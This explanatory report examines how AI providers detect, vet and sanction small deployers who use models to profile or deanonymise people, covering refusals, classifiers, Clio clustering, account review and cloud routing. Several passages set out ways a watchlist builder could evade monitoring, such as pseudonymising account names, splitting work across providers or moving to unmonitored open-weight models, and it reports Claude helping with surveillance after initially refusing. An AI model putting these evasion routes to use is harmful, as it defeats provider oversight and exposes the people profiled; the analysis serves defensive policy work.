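Even a provider that receives every field lacks several facts it would need to judge a profiling product:

- The request doesn't show where the data came from. Posts that a deployer pastes into the input may be public, bought from a broker or copied from a private group. The provider has better evidence only if its own search tool found them.
- It doesn't show whether the person profiled agreed. A deployer can write in the system prompt that everybody has signed a consent form, and the provider can't check this from the request.
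- It doesn't show who the end user is, unless the deployer or the user happens to say so in the text.
- It doesn't show what happens to the answer. The deployer's software may add it to an anonymous total, show it to a recruiter or send it to the police.
- It doesn't show which other models the product uses.

Splitting work among providers matters especially for deanonymisation. A deployer could give the summarising, searching and comparing stages of Lermen and colleagues' method to three different companies. The company that did the summarising would see only a request to list somebody's interests and background. The company that did the searching might receive only text to convert into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The company that compared the candidates would see the most incriminating request, but might not see the posts behind the summaries.

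A provider also cannot assume that its own model wrote the text attributed to it. In Anthropic's API, the deployer supplies the previous turns of the conversation, including Claude's, so another model or a person could have written the turns attributed to Claude. Anthropic could check them against its own records, but only if it had kept those records.

### Who can see and act on each route

If a deployer accesses the model through another company, the provider that wrote the usage policy may not receive any of the deployer's prompts.

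| Route | Who receives prompts and answers | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| Direct API | The provider | The provider |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Azure or Google Cloud | The cloud company, and possibly the model's developer | The cloud company, and possibly the model's developer |
| Routing service | The routing service and the company that runs the model | Either company |
| Open-weight model on a rented service | The host | The host |
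| Open-weight model on the deployer's own machines | The deployer alone | No AI company |

#### Cloud platforms

Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from many developers. AWS runs the models in its own accounts, which the developers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. If a small firm builds a watchlist with Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic's rules still apply to the firm, but AWS has to notice the violation.

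In 2026 this arrangement nearly changed for Anthropic's strongest models. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, where staff might review them. AWS listed sharing with the provider as the only setting under which Fable 5 would run. As of October, AWS's *Data retention* calls that setting "legacy" and says that AWS doesn't pass content to model developers, even for customers who still have the setting switched on. AWS may instead do the human review itself, because Anthropic requires it as a condition of access to Fable 5.

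Anthropic can therefore influence monitoring on Bedrock without seeing the traffic. Its retention rules also apply to some customers who use Claude through Google's and Microsoft's clouds. But setting these conditions doesn't give Anthropic all the evidence it may need to investigate a case. If somebody profiles people through both Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, AWS and Anthropic each have only part of the evidence.

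According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated systems may look for violations of AWS's terms or the model developer's. If AWS suspects misuse, it may email the customer to ask how they are using the service, and may suspend them if they break the terms or don't reply. Asking is useful in profiling cases because the answer can include facts that no API request contains, though the customer can lie.

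AWS also leaves part of the checking to customers. It advises public-sector bodies to confirm that the model's developer allows their intended use, and lists surveillance and profiling among the uses that developers may restrict.

A deployer can also buy Anthropic's service through AWS without using Bedrock. AWS describes this option, Claude Platform on AWS, as a third-party service that Anthropic provides. Each response has one tracking number for AWS and another for Anthropic, so both companies can trace it. Anthropic probably sees about as much of this traffic as it does of traffic through its own API. Two small firms could therefore run the same profiling product on Claude and both pay through AWS, but be visible to different companies because one uses Bedrock and the other uses Claude Platform on AWS.

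On Azure, Microsoft accepts much the same request as OpenAI, including the safety identifier. A separate field also identifies the end user, but its stated purpose is to keep each user's stored data apart, not to detect abuse. Whether Microsoft or OpenAI reviews a suspicious prompt depends on the arrangement for the particular model. Review on Google's cloud platform, long known as Vertex, also varies by model. Customers of either cloud have an account with the cloud company, so it at least knows who is paying.

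Providers may separate storage from monitoring even further in future. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system in which the data used for misuse detection stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. The system is meant for large organisations with strict privacy requirements, so it will probably matter less to small deployers.

#### Resellers and routing services

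A routing service gives a developer one connection to models from many companies. The developer can switch models by changing a few words of code, and the service may switch automatically if a model is unavailable. The service can see requests that go to several providers, while each provider sees only the requests sent to it. The routing service may therefore be the only company besides the deployer that could recognise a product whose stages run on different providers' models.

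What a provider learns about end users depends on the deployer and on any gateway that relays the deployer's requests. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how Vercel's gateway passes on a code for each user, if the deployer supplies one, in the form that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta expects. If the gateway switches to another provider, it sends the code with the request.

Vercel also passes on codes for models that run on Bedrock. AWS doesn't share content with Anthropic, so a code sent with a request to Claude on Bedrock probably helps AWS rather than Anthropic.

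When a deployer requests embeddings, Vercel passes the user's identifying code to OpenAI's models but not to other companies' models. Any other company that supplies embeddings for the search stage of deanonymisation therefore receives text without instructions, a stated purpose or the user's code.

Resellers pose a similar problem, because the provider's direct customer may be selling access to dozens of firms. Anthropic's new profiles would let a reseller register each firm separately. If the reseller doesn't, Anthropic may see permitted and forbidden work mixed under one account, and suspending that account would affect all of the reseller's clients.

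#### Open-weight models

When a deployer runs an open-weight model on their own machines, the model's developer can neither monitor the product nor switch it off. A licence might forbid profiling, but the developer would have to learn of any violation some other way, such as from a journalist or a victim.

Many small deployers would rather rent a machine than buy one. A company that hosts the model for them may be able to see their traffic, but won't necessarily examine it closely. On Bedrock, AWS keeps suspicious traffic from most OpenAI models for automated analysis, but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. AWS could still use its general abuse detection on the gpt-oss models, but a deployer who wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to prefer them if they are good enough for the job.

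### The same 25 posts from two customers

Suppose two customers of Anthropic's API each collect the same 25 public posts about rising electricity prices and ask Claude for every author's likely location, age group and political leaning. One is a market researcher whose client, an energy company, wants to know which groups of people are most unhappy about the prices. The other is making a watchlist of people who might join a protest.

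| Field | Market researcher | Watchlist builder |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Estimate three attributes for each author | The same |
| Input | 25 posts with account names | The same |
| Answer format | One row per account | The same |
| Tools | None | The same |
| Answer | 25 rows of estimates | The same, apart from chance variation |
| Amount of text | About 2,000 words | The same |
| End-user identifier | None | The same |
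| Account, payment and network address | The researcher's | The watchlist builder's |

Only the last row differs, and it helps only if the account includes a revealing detail, such as the name of a well-known surveillance firm. A lone developer's account probably would not.

The consequences depend on which provider's rules apply. If both had used OpenAI, the purpose might not have mattered, because OpenAI bans inferring sensitive attributes about individuals, and political leaning is presumably one. OpenAI could then object to either request based on that request alone. Anthropic allows aggregated analysis, and the researcher plans to report only percentages. But the researcher adds up the rows in a spreadsheet after Claude has answered, so Anthropic never sees the step that makes the work acceptable.

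More requests could separate the two. Suppose that each customer sends 40 requests, with 25 accounts in each. If the researcher draws a random sample each time from 100,000 people who post about electricity, the expected number of different accounts is

$$100{,}000 \times \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{25}{100{,}000}\right)^{40}\right) \approx 995$$

The watchlist builder has already chosen whom to follow and sends the same 25 accounts every time. A count of different accounts would therefore come to 25 for the watchlist builder and about 995 for the other customer, although their individual requests would look alike. To make that count, Anthropic would need to keep some record of the account names between requests, which it may be unable to do for customers with zero data retention.

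A provider might learn even more from the follow-up questions. A researcher would probably ask how opinions differ between age groups. Somebody building a watchlist would be more likely to ask for a particular person's real name or employer, or to give the model a tool that sends an alert when that person posts again. The customer might also switch from submitting posts with a broad mix of opinions to submitting those of organisers and their friends.

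None of these signals is conclusive. Market researchers sometimes follow the same panel of volunteers for months, so they would send the same accounts to the API every week. Someone starting a watchlist may first screen thousands of strangers to decide whom to follow, which would look like the researcher's sampling.

A careful watchlist builder could also hide the repetition by replacing each account name with a random number before sending the posts, keeping the key private, and using new numbers the next week. Claude would label the posts just as well. A responsible researcher might also remove the names, to protect the people in the sample.

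The watchlist builder could also use Claude only for the estimates and do everything else with an open-weight model run at home. Anthropic would then never receive the searches for real names or the alerts. It would see only the requests to estimate location, age group and political leaning, which a market researcher might also send.

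## How do providers pick out profiling from ordinary use?

No single check would reliably distinguish market research from building a watchlist, so providers combine several. The model may refuse a request, or a classifier may flag or block it. If neither happens, the provider can still review the account later or hear about the product from someone outside the company. Anthropic has described these checks in some detail, though other providers may combine them differently.

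| Layer | What it examines | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | One request, with any earlier messages sent along with it | Before the answer |
| Classifiers | Requests and answers | Before or during the answer if they block or steer it, otherwise afterwards |
| Account review | Many requests from one account | After some answers |
| Clustering | Summaries of traffic from many accounts | After the answers |
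| Account linking | Technical traces and habits that accounts share | After the answers, though it can stop a banned customer from returning |
| Human investigation | Flagged conversations and public sources | After the answers |
| Outside tips | Evidence from other companies, journalists, researchers or victims | Usually after the product is in use |

The timing of a ban matters more for some products than for others. Once an app has revealed an anonymous blogger's name, a ban cannot undo the exposure and protects only later targets. A watchlist does its harm over months, so a provider that cuts it off after a week still prevents most of the monitoring.

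### Why profiling is harder to recognise than malware

Providers can recognise some forbidden content without knowing anything about the customer. Anthropic compares images uploaded to its own products with a database of hashes, which are short codes computed from known images of child sexual abuse. A match identifies an image as forbidden, whatever the uploader's purpose.

Malware is less clear-cut, because security researchers write attack code too. But such requests contain technical material that most customers never need, so a provider can block many of them without blocking too much legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model reproduced 52.7% of 1,507 known software vulnerabilities, with one attempt at each, when safeguards were off, and none when the default safeguards were on. Anthropic also blocks some chemical weapons content that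 has no peaceful use.

A provider could not treat profiling the same way without blocking much of recruitment and market research, because the material is ordinary text. That text may not show the purpose of the profiling or whether the person consented, and Anthropic's rules often depend on these. OpenAI's flat bans depend on neither, so they should be somewhat easier to enforce.

False alarms are also harder to justify for profiling than for biological weapons. A provider may accept many false alarms to stop one biological weapon, since the harm could be catastrophic and few customers have a legitimate reason to ask about one. Profiling usually harms one person or a small group at a time, and many customers handle personal data lawfully.

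Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detection by model providers. They suggest three measures outside a model provider's control. The websites holding people's posts could limit how fast software can download user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports.

### Refusal by the model

Refusal works however a deployer reaches the model, including through cloud platforms where the model's developer sees no traffic, because the model itself processes every request. Refusal also requires no stored data.

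Anthropic tests how reliably each new model refuses harmful requests. It tested Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, with single prompts in seven languages across 16 policy areas. Through the API, with no system prompt, the model responded safely to 96.65% of the harmful prompts. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, it responded safely to 99.20%, because the system prompt there includes safety instructions. Unsafe answers were about four times as common through the API. Answers about illegal drugs probably account for much of this difference, so it may not hold for surveillance. Still, deployers who write their own system prompts don't automatically get claude.ai's safety instructions.

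Those instructions have a cost. Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of sensitive but legitimate prompts through the API and 1.54% on claude.ai.

Anthropic also tests longer conversations. Its policy experts describe an imaginary user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user over several turns. Anthropic then counts the conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. It substantially revised the tracking and surveillance conversations for Sonnet 5 to keep up with changes in how people misuse models.

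Reviewers who read the transcripts noticed that Sonnet 5 treated building a method differently from using it. In one surveillance test, it gave the user the taxonomy they wanted for profiling people, but declined to use it to classify people by their social media posts.

These conversations resemble a person chatting with Claude more than a deployer's software sending requests. In the cybersecurity tests, for example, Sonnet 5 asked about the purpose of the work earlier than its predecessor did. Such a question is useful when someone is there to answer it, but a program that sends 1,000 fixed requests overnight may record it as a failed answer and move on.

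Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes a test closer to an automated product. Anthropic (2026) gave its models control of a computer in a closed environment and asked them to carry out 112 harmful tasks. Some involved surveillance or collecting people's data without permission, and others involved harmful content or large-scale abuse.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.9% |
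| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 87.5% |

Refusal rates rose considerably between the two Haiku models, but even Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse about one task in eight. The percentages combine all three kinds of task, so the rate for surveillance alone could be noticeably higher or lower. They also measure the models without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

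Requests in real use are often less obviously harmful than those in tests. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes how Claude refused explicit profiling requests from Iranian state-linked users but helped them with many requests to build surveillance software. The code for a browser extension or a dashboard probably looked like any other programming job. In a separate case, Claude refused a request for a surveillance report, then helped after further prompting. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, models seldom refused to link records to people, which also suggests that refusal mainly stops requests with an explicit harmful aim.

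### Classifiers on requests and answers

Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that it has prompted or trained to look for particular types of violation. Several can run at once while the main model answers. When one detects a likely violation, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer, which it says it might do for spam or malware. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer. Anthropic also uses the results when it later decides what action to take on the account, from a warning to termination.

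Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which limits how much computation the company can spend on each request. Judging carefully whether a background check is legitimate would take more computation than spotting a familiar type of spam, and the classifier would still lack information about whether the person being checked had consented.

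*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how such classifiers handle personal data. It compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a Claude model on 500,000 conversations from claude.ai. The model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The researchers then grouped the conversations by topic and looked for topics where the scores and the classifiers disagreed.

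The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 across topics. But the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV or a job application. Tamkin and colleagues suspect the personal details were responsible, since such details are also common in the targeting and tracking that Anthropic forbids. The classifiers also flagged too many conversations about choosing profile pictures and headshots.

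The classifiers also missed some violations. They flagged 60% of a group of conversations about extremely violent and sexual novels, and 31% of a group about unrestricted role-play. Neither group concerned profiling, so these figures show only that the classifiers could miss a large share of conversations on a forbidden topic.

The comparison treats the model's concern score as correct, so it would miss any mistake that the model and the classifiers both made. Anthropic has since replaced its models, and the error rates have probably changed. CVs are still hard to distinguish from dossiers, because both list a person's name, employer, education and home town.

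### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when few accounts break the rule. Similarly, most of the names a deanonymisation tool gives can be wrong when few of the people it searches for have a match. In an invented example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) profile people unlawfully. Its detector flags 90% of these offenders and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts, so it flags 900 offenders and 9,990 accounts that did not break the rule.

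The detector then finds 900 offenders and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 other accounts, which is 9,990. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8\%$$

A provider that banned every flagged account would ban about 11 innocent customers for each offender. Many of those innocent customers would be recruiters, market researchers and fraud investigators, because their lawful work looks most like prohibited profiling.

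Catching every offender instead of 90% of them raises the share of correct flags only to 9%. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of other accounts instead of 1% raises it to 47%. If offenders make up 0.01% of accounts, ten times fewer than assumed, and the original 90% and 1% rates hold, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

A provider can clear some of the innocent accounts by checking the flagged ones again. Suppose this second check keeps 90% of the offenders. If it uses new evidence, such as the product's website, it might keep only 5% of the innocent accounts. If it relies on mostly the same text as the detector, it will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes and might keep half of the innocent accounts. The last column assumes that a person then spends 15 minutes on each remaining account.

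| Checks | Offenders still flagged | Others still flagged | Flags that are right | Human review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | About 2,700 hours |
| Second check with new evidence | 810 | About 500 | 62% | About 330 hours |
| Second check on similar evidence | 810 | 4,995 | 14% | About 1,450 hours |

Either second check also misses 90 offenders whom the detector had found, so 190 of the original 1,000 now escape. That may be worth it to avoid banning thousands of innocent customers, but the harm would fall on the people whom those 190 accounts profile.

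The arithmetic gets worse if a single flagged request is enough to flag the account. An innocent deployer who sends 1,000 requests a month, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of at least one:

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

A provider therefore has to consider how many requests it flagged, out of how many, and whether they form a pattern.

### Reviewing an account over time

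Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to find behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. A model summarises each interaction, and the system then analyses the summaries together for signs of a problem with the account. Anthropic says it applies the method to computer use and cyber misuse, and gives automated influence operations and other large-scale misuse as examples of what it can reveal.

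The same approach could in principle reveal that the watchlist builder keeps asking about the same 25 people, but only if the summaries kept enough detail to tell one set of people from another. Summaries that left out every name to protect privacy would also hide the repetition.

Anthropic also compares an account's activity with typical use and looks for unusual spikes. A spike is probably a weak signal of profiling by a small deployer, because a harmless app's traffic can jump when it becomes popular, and a watchlist of 25 people may produce very little traffic.

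By September 2026 Anthropic was arguing more strongly for looking across requests. Its announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that keeps monitoring data in storage the customer controls, says that the most sophisticated misuse can extend over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so it is not enough to check each interaction separately and discard the data immediately. Anthropic had introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5 for this reason. A product that ran every Monday would appear four or five times in 30 days of data.

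The new system analyses a rolling window of traffic. Anthropic says it looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials, but does not list profiling. The system sends its warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. This suits cases of stolen credentials, where the customer is the victim, but it would do little to stop a customer who was profiling people deliberately.

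OpenAI has announced a different approach, called Private Safety Processing, for its most advanced models. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes it as a way to monitor for safety without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. Its usefulness for detecting slow, repeated profiling would depend on whether OpenAI keeps any other record linking requests from one week to the next.

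### Clustering traffic with Clio

A classifier looks for violations that somebody has already thought of. Clustering starts from the traffic instead, by sorting conversations into groups and letting an analyst look for groups that seem suspicious. Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", is Anthropic's system for doing this. Tamkin and colleagues described the 2024 version in detail:

1. **Sample:** Clio takes a sample of conversations. An analyst can narrow it with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a conversation concerns an election, which a small model answers for each one.
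2. **Summarise:** a model describes what the user wanted in at most two sentences, leaving out names, places and other identifying details. Clio also records attributes such as the language and the number of turns.
3. **Embed:** another model converts each summary into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers.
4. **Cluster:** an algorithm called k-means groups the summaries whose embeddings are similar.
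5. **Label:** a stronger model reads 50 summaries from a group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a name and description that distinguish the group.
6. **Arrange:** the system sorts the groups into broader categories, so that an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to something specific.

The k-means step tries to make the following total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x \in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

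Here k is the number of clusters, Cⱼ is one of them, x is the list of numbers for a summary in it, and μ is the average of the lists in that cluster. The algorithm assigns each summary to the cluster with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats. Anthropic does not publish its values of k, because they could indicate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running the process on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

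#### Privacy thresholds

In ordinary research runs, Clio applies four protections. The conversation summaries leave out private information, and so do the cluster descriptions. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations. Finally, a model rates the remaining descriptions from 1 (identifies an individual or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3 means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, which Tamkin and colleagues treat as acceptable.

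In a test of these protections on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, as did about 1.5% of the summaries. None of the final cluster descriptions scored below 4. The auditor was 98% accurate on a separate set of 1,237 examples. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since examined whether an attacker could extract private information from this kind of system.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. It has to do something like this, because a minimum cluster size would exclude a lone developer's watchlist. But the reassuring test results for the final descriptions therefore do not apply to enforcement runs.

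#### Accuracy

Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 ordinary topics, and Clio sorted 94% of them correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. They attribute the fall partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which may also have made the artificial conversations worse.

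People also checked 200 real conversations against their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests, though they tended to keep the most harmful ones.

None of these figures is a detection rate for profiling. The 84% measures how well Clio puts conversations under the right heading, such as academic cheating. A profiling request might go under an accurate heading such as "analyse social media posts" and attract no attention.

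#### What Clio can find

Clio works best when many conversations are suspiciously similar. In one case, it grouped conversations in which many accounts were used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were part of a coordinated effort to abuse the service, and removed them.

A small deployer's profiling product might stand out for a similar reason, since its software may send almost identical instructions thousands of times, so that one account forms its own cluster. But Clio might instead group it with the market researchers, because it clusters conversations by what the user wants done, and both customers want the same estimates. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish a user's intent and is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

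There is also little evidence about how well Clio works on API traffic. Anthropic was running it on part of that traffic for safety investigations in 2024, excluding some customers with zero data retention, but all the real conversations behind the published results came from individual users of claude.ai.

In August 2025, Anthropic was still using Clio to measure how people use Claude and to group conversations by topic. It presented hierarchical summarisation as a separate tool for finding concerns about accounts. Hierarchical summarisation is probably more relevant to a small deployer's profiling product, because the evidence is likely to be in one customer's activity over time.

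### Linking accounts and investigating them

When investigators find one offending account, they look for others that belong to the same people. In the September threat report, Anthropic describes finding a second group of accounts behind a China-based monitoring operation because they shared infrastructure with the first. It also saw two related cases use the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that routes many customers' internet traffic through shared addresses. Because strangers can share a VPN address, a match is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger when the accounts also use the same unusual report template or vocabulary.

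A lone developer may have only one account, with no others to link it to. For small deployers, linking accounts is probably most useful after a ban, when the provider wants to recognise the same product under a new name.

In the process that Anthropic described in 2024, people decided whether to ban somebody over a suspicious cluster. Anthropic took no automatic action on Clio's results alone, and a few designated staff read the conversations first. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the later stages. Investigators work out what the customer was doing and how, identify who was responsible if the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then use what they learned to improve the classifiers, which may help Anthropic act earlier in future cases, even if it discovered the original case too late to protect the victim.

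Human investigators can use evidence that a classifier never receives. In June 2026 they banned an account that had used Claude to estimate people's location, demographic group and political leanings from batches of about 25 posts, much as the two customers compared earlier did. The estimates alone would have been consistent with market research, but the output also included Arabic briefings in the style of government reports. The investigators could also compare the activity with a surveillance company's leaked brochure, which journalists had described in 2023.

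Human reviewers have limited time, and Anthropic's threat intelligence team concentrates on the most severe misuse. A two-person firm that sells secret background checks on tenants would presumably be a lower priority than a state security service, even if both broke the same rule.

Leads can also come from outside the provider. Anthropic uses intelligence partners and public sources, and it monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums where people might discuss misuse. OpenAI told Anthropic about a customer who had returned to OpenAI's platform after earlier misuse, and the tip led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya. That was an influence operation, but similar tips between providers could help when a profiling product moves from one to another.

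Tips could be especially valuable against profiling because they can supply facts the provider lacks. A product's website may advertise that the product unmasks anonymous critics, and a victim knows that she never consented. But to send a useful tip, the victim has to learn that the product exists and which company's model it uses, and a small deployer may never have disclosed either fact.

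## How are small developers vetted and sanctioned?

A provider could reduce guesswork about a product's purpose by asking the developer before launch. OpenAI used to do this for every application, and Microsoft asked customers who wanted OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Both have since stopped asking most customers. The remaining checks mainly establish developers' identities, so providers depend on sanctions to control what they do.

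### OpenAI's review before launch

OpenAI opened its API in 2020 as a private beta and approved both customers and their uses. It required a "production review" before any application could go live. Reviewers asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. An application with too few safeguards against its own end users could lose access even if the developer meant no harm.

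In a later version of the review form, OpenAI asked developers for their LinkedIn page, company and website, a short description of the application, and its intended customers. It also required a video of each feature in use, including at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI asked about safeguards too, and suggested the handling of personal information as one topic the developer might cover. It usually replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or further questions.

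The video for the dating-safety app discussed earlier would have shown somebody typing in a stranger's name and receiving a report. A reviewer could have seen this in two minutes, while piecing it together from traffic might take weeks, and could have asked whether the stranger had agreed. But the developer could also have filmed a harmless version of the app, or added a trust score after approval.

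The review also had a size threshold. Packt's *Going live*, from a developer guide, says that OpenAI counted an application as live once it served more than five people, including colleagues. OpenAI could immediately revoke the API key of a developer who went live without approval. A contractor working alone to compile a watchlist would have stayed below the threshold, so the review was weakest when the deployer did the profiling personally.

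OpenAI relaxed these requirements in stages. In November 2021 it removed the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment immediately, but it kept the review before launch (OpenAI, 2021). When it stopped making developers wait for approval the next year, one developer worried about spending months on an application and learning only after release that they had misunderstood the rules (*New Open AI App Review Process*). Developers of borderline profiling products still face that risk because several of the rules they have to follow are ambiguous.

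In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* listed the end of the app review among changes made in response to developers' feedback, and said better automated monitoring had made it possible. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* quoted a spokesperson who gave a second reason, that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" anyway. The spokesperson called the new approach "post-hoc detection", in which OpenAI monitors traffic and investigates applications that look problematic.

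The high approval rate may mean that the review seldom found anything wrong, or that developers who expected a refusal never applied. It is also weak evidence about profiling in particular, because the models of that period were much worse at reading a person's posts and searching the web, so fewer people would have tried to build a profiling product.

### Microsoft's registration forms

In 2023, Microsoft still required developers to apply for access to its Azure OpenAI service and describe their intended use, according to CIO Dive. Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* then restricted customers to the uses they had selected on a registration form, which they had to submit again to add another use.

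Microsoft's rule addressed changes in an application's purpose after launch, which a single review before launch could not catch. The brand-sentiment dashboard described earlier started as a measure of public opinion and gradually became a list of critics. The rule would have required its developer to declare the new purpose. A dishonest developer could have failed to do so, but an honest one would have had a reason to think about the change.

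Microsoft applied similar conditions to some facial identification and celebrity recognition features. According to an older help page, it limited these services and Azure OpenAI to particular uses and to customers it managed directly. Applicants had to use an organisation's email address, and a decision took five to ten business days or longer. Those conditions would have excluded many lone developers regardless of what they planned to build, even though most plan nothing harmful.

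Microsoft had removed the form for Azure OpenAI by February 2025, when a volunteer moderator on its forum confirmed the change in reply to a question from Efff dd (2025), in *OpenAI per Subscription*. Microsoft now makes the models it sells on Azure available to all Azure customers by default, but it still requires registration for certain restricted models and for customers who want to modify the content filters or abuse monitoring.

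Microsoft's requirement that developers ask for weaker filters is unlikely to bring many profiling products to its attention. When Microsoft introduced the filters, it described them as a way to catch abusive, hateful or offensive content. Background reports contain little of that, so their developers have no need to ask.

### Identity and business checks

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that organisations might have to provide a government-issued ID to use some future models (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*). The current system, described in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, covers certain products, features, models and programmes. Anthropic has a similar system.

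| Check | When the provider may ask | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, identity | Before access to certain products, features or models | A physical government ID and sometimes a selfie |
| OpenAI, business | The same | Legal name, address and activities or intended use, with official numbers and documents if requested |
| Anthropic, individual | For certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, or safety and compliance reasons | A physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie |
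| Anthropic, organisation | The same | Legal name, address and registration number, plus an individual's ID and sometimes a selfie |

Most of these details establish that a person or company exists. OpenAI's business check may also cover what the organisation does or how it intends to use the models, so it is the closest current equivalent of the old review. But OpenAI describes checks of business registers, tax records and compliance risks, and doesn't mention a demonstration of the product.

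Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who somebody is, so passing the check doesn't mean Anthropic has approved the product. It may still ban a verified customer who repeatedly breaks its rules. Persona, the company that carries out the checks, holds the ID and selfie, but Anthropic's staff can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

Many small deployers may never face a check. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reported that, according to Anthropic, the new ID requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts it had flagged for possible violations. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that the revised privacy policy covered consumer plans and not business subscriptions. Anthropic can ask organisations for verification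 under a separate business process, but says it is introducing this for only a few uses.

Failing OpenAI's check also has limited consequences, because developers keep their existing access and miss only what passing would have unlocked. Chen and colleagues' profiling agent already worked well on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a developer restricted to older models could still build a useful profiling product.

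Providers still vet customers by purpose in a few other fields. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes Daybreak, a programme through which security professionals can apply for access to models trained to reproduce software vulnerabilities and test defences. OpenAI also has a special access programme for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Safeguards* lists a help article on a Cyber Verification Program, but none on an equivalent for people-search or background-check products.

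A programme of this kind would be harder to design for profiling. The cybersecurity and life science programmes give approved customers access to abilities that the provider otherwise restricts. Profiling relies on reading, summarising and searching, which every customer can use from the first day, so a provider has nothing comparable to withhold from unapproved developers. It could instead require anyone who builds a product about individuals to register, much as OpenAI once did for all applications. Registration would probably bring in honest background-check firms but might miss those with something to hide.

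### From a warning to a ban

A provider that suspects a violation can choose from several sanctions. OpenAI describes its sanctions in guides to its API safety checks and to account warnings and closures. Anthropic describes its own mainly in *Safeguards warnings and appeals* and *Our Approach to User Safety*, and Google mainly in *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the Gemini API. The table lists the sanctions from mildest to most severe.

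| Sanction | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Emails the customer, sometimes with a deadline | Warns API customers according to violations across the whole account | Emails the customer to discuss the use |
| Changed safety settings | May hold back an answer during extra checks | May temporarily make its filters more sensitive | None described |
| Throttling | May limit access to models | Describes none for its own customers | May set temporary usage limits |
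| Suspension | Temporary | May put an organisation on hold | Temporary |
| Ban | May close the account permanently | May ban the account | May close access to Gemini and other Google services |

The usage policy of Mistral, a French provider, has a shorter list of sanctions: temporary suspension, permanent termination and, where appropriate, a report to the authorities.

Providers don't promise to follow this order. OpenAI gives customers a warning and a chance to correct the problem only for some violations. Anthropic lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, and a warning wouldn't fix that problem. Google describes closing an account as a last resort for serious violations.

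#### Warnings

OpenAI publishes a timetable for one type of warning. It classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, and an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. But these checks may cover only biology and chemistry, as OpenAI's blocks on individual users do, and not privacy violations.

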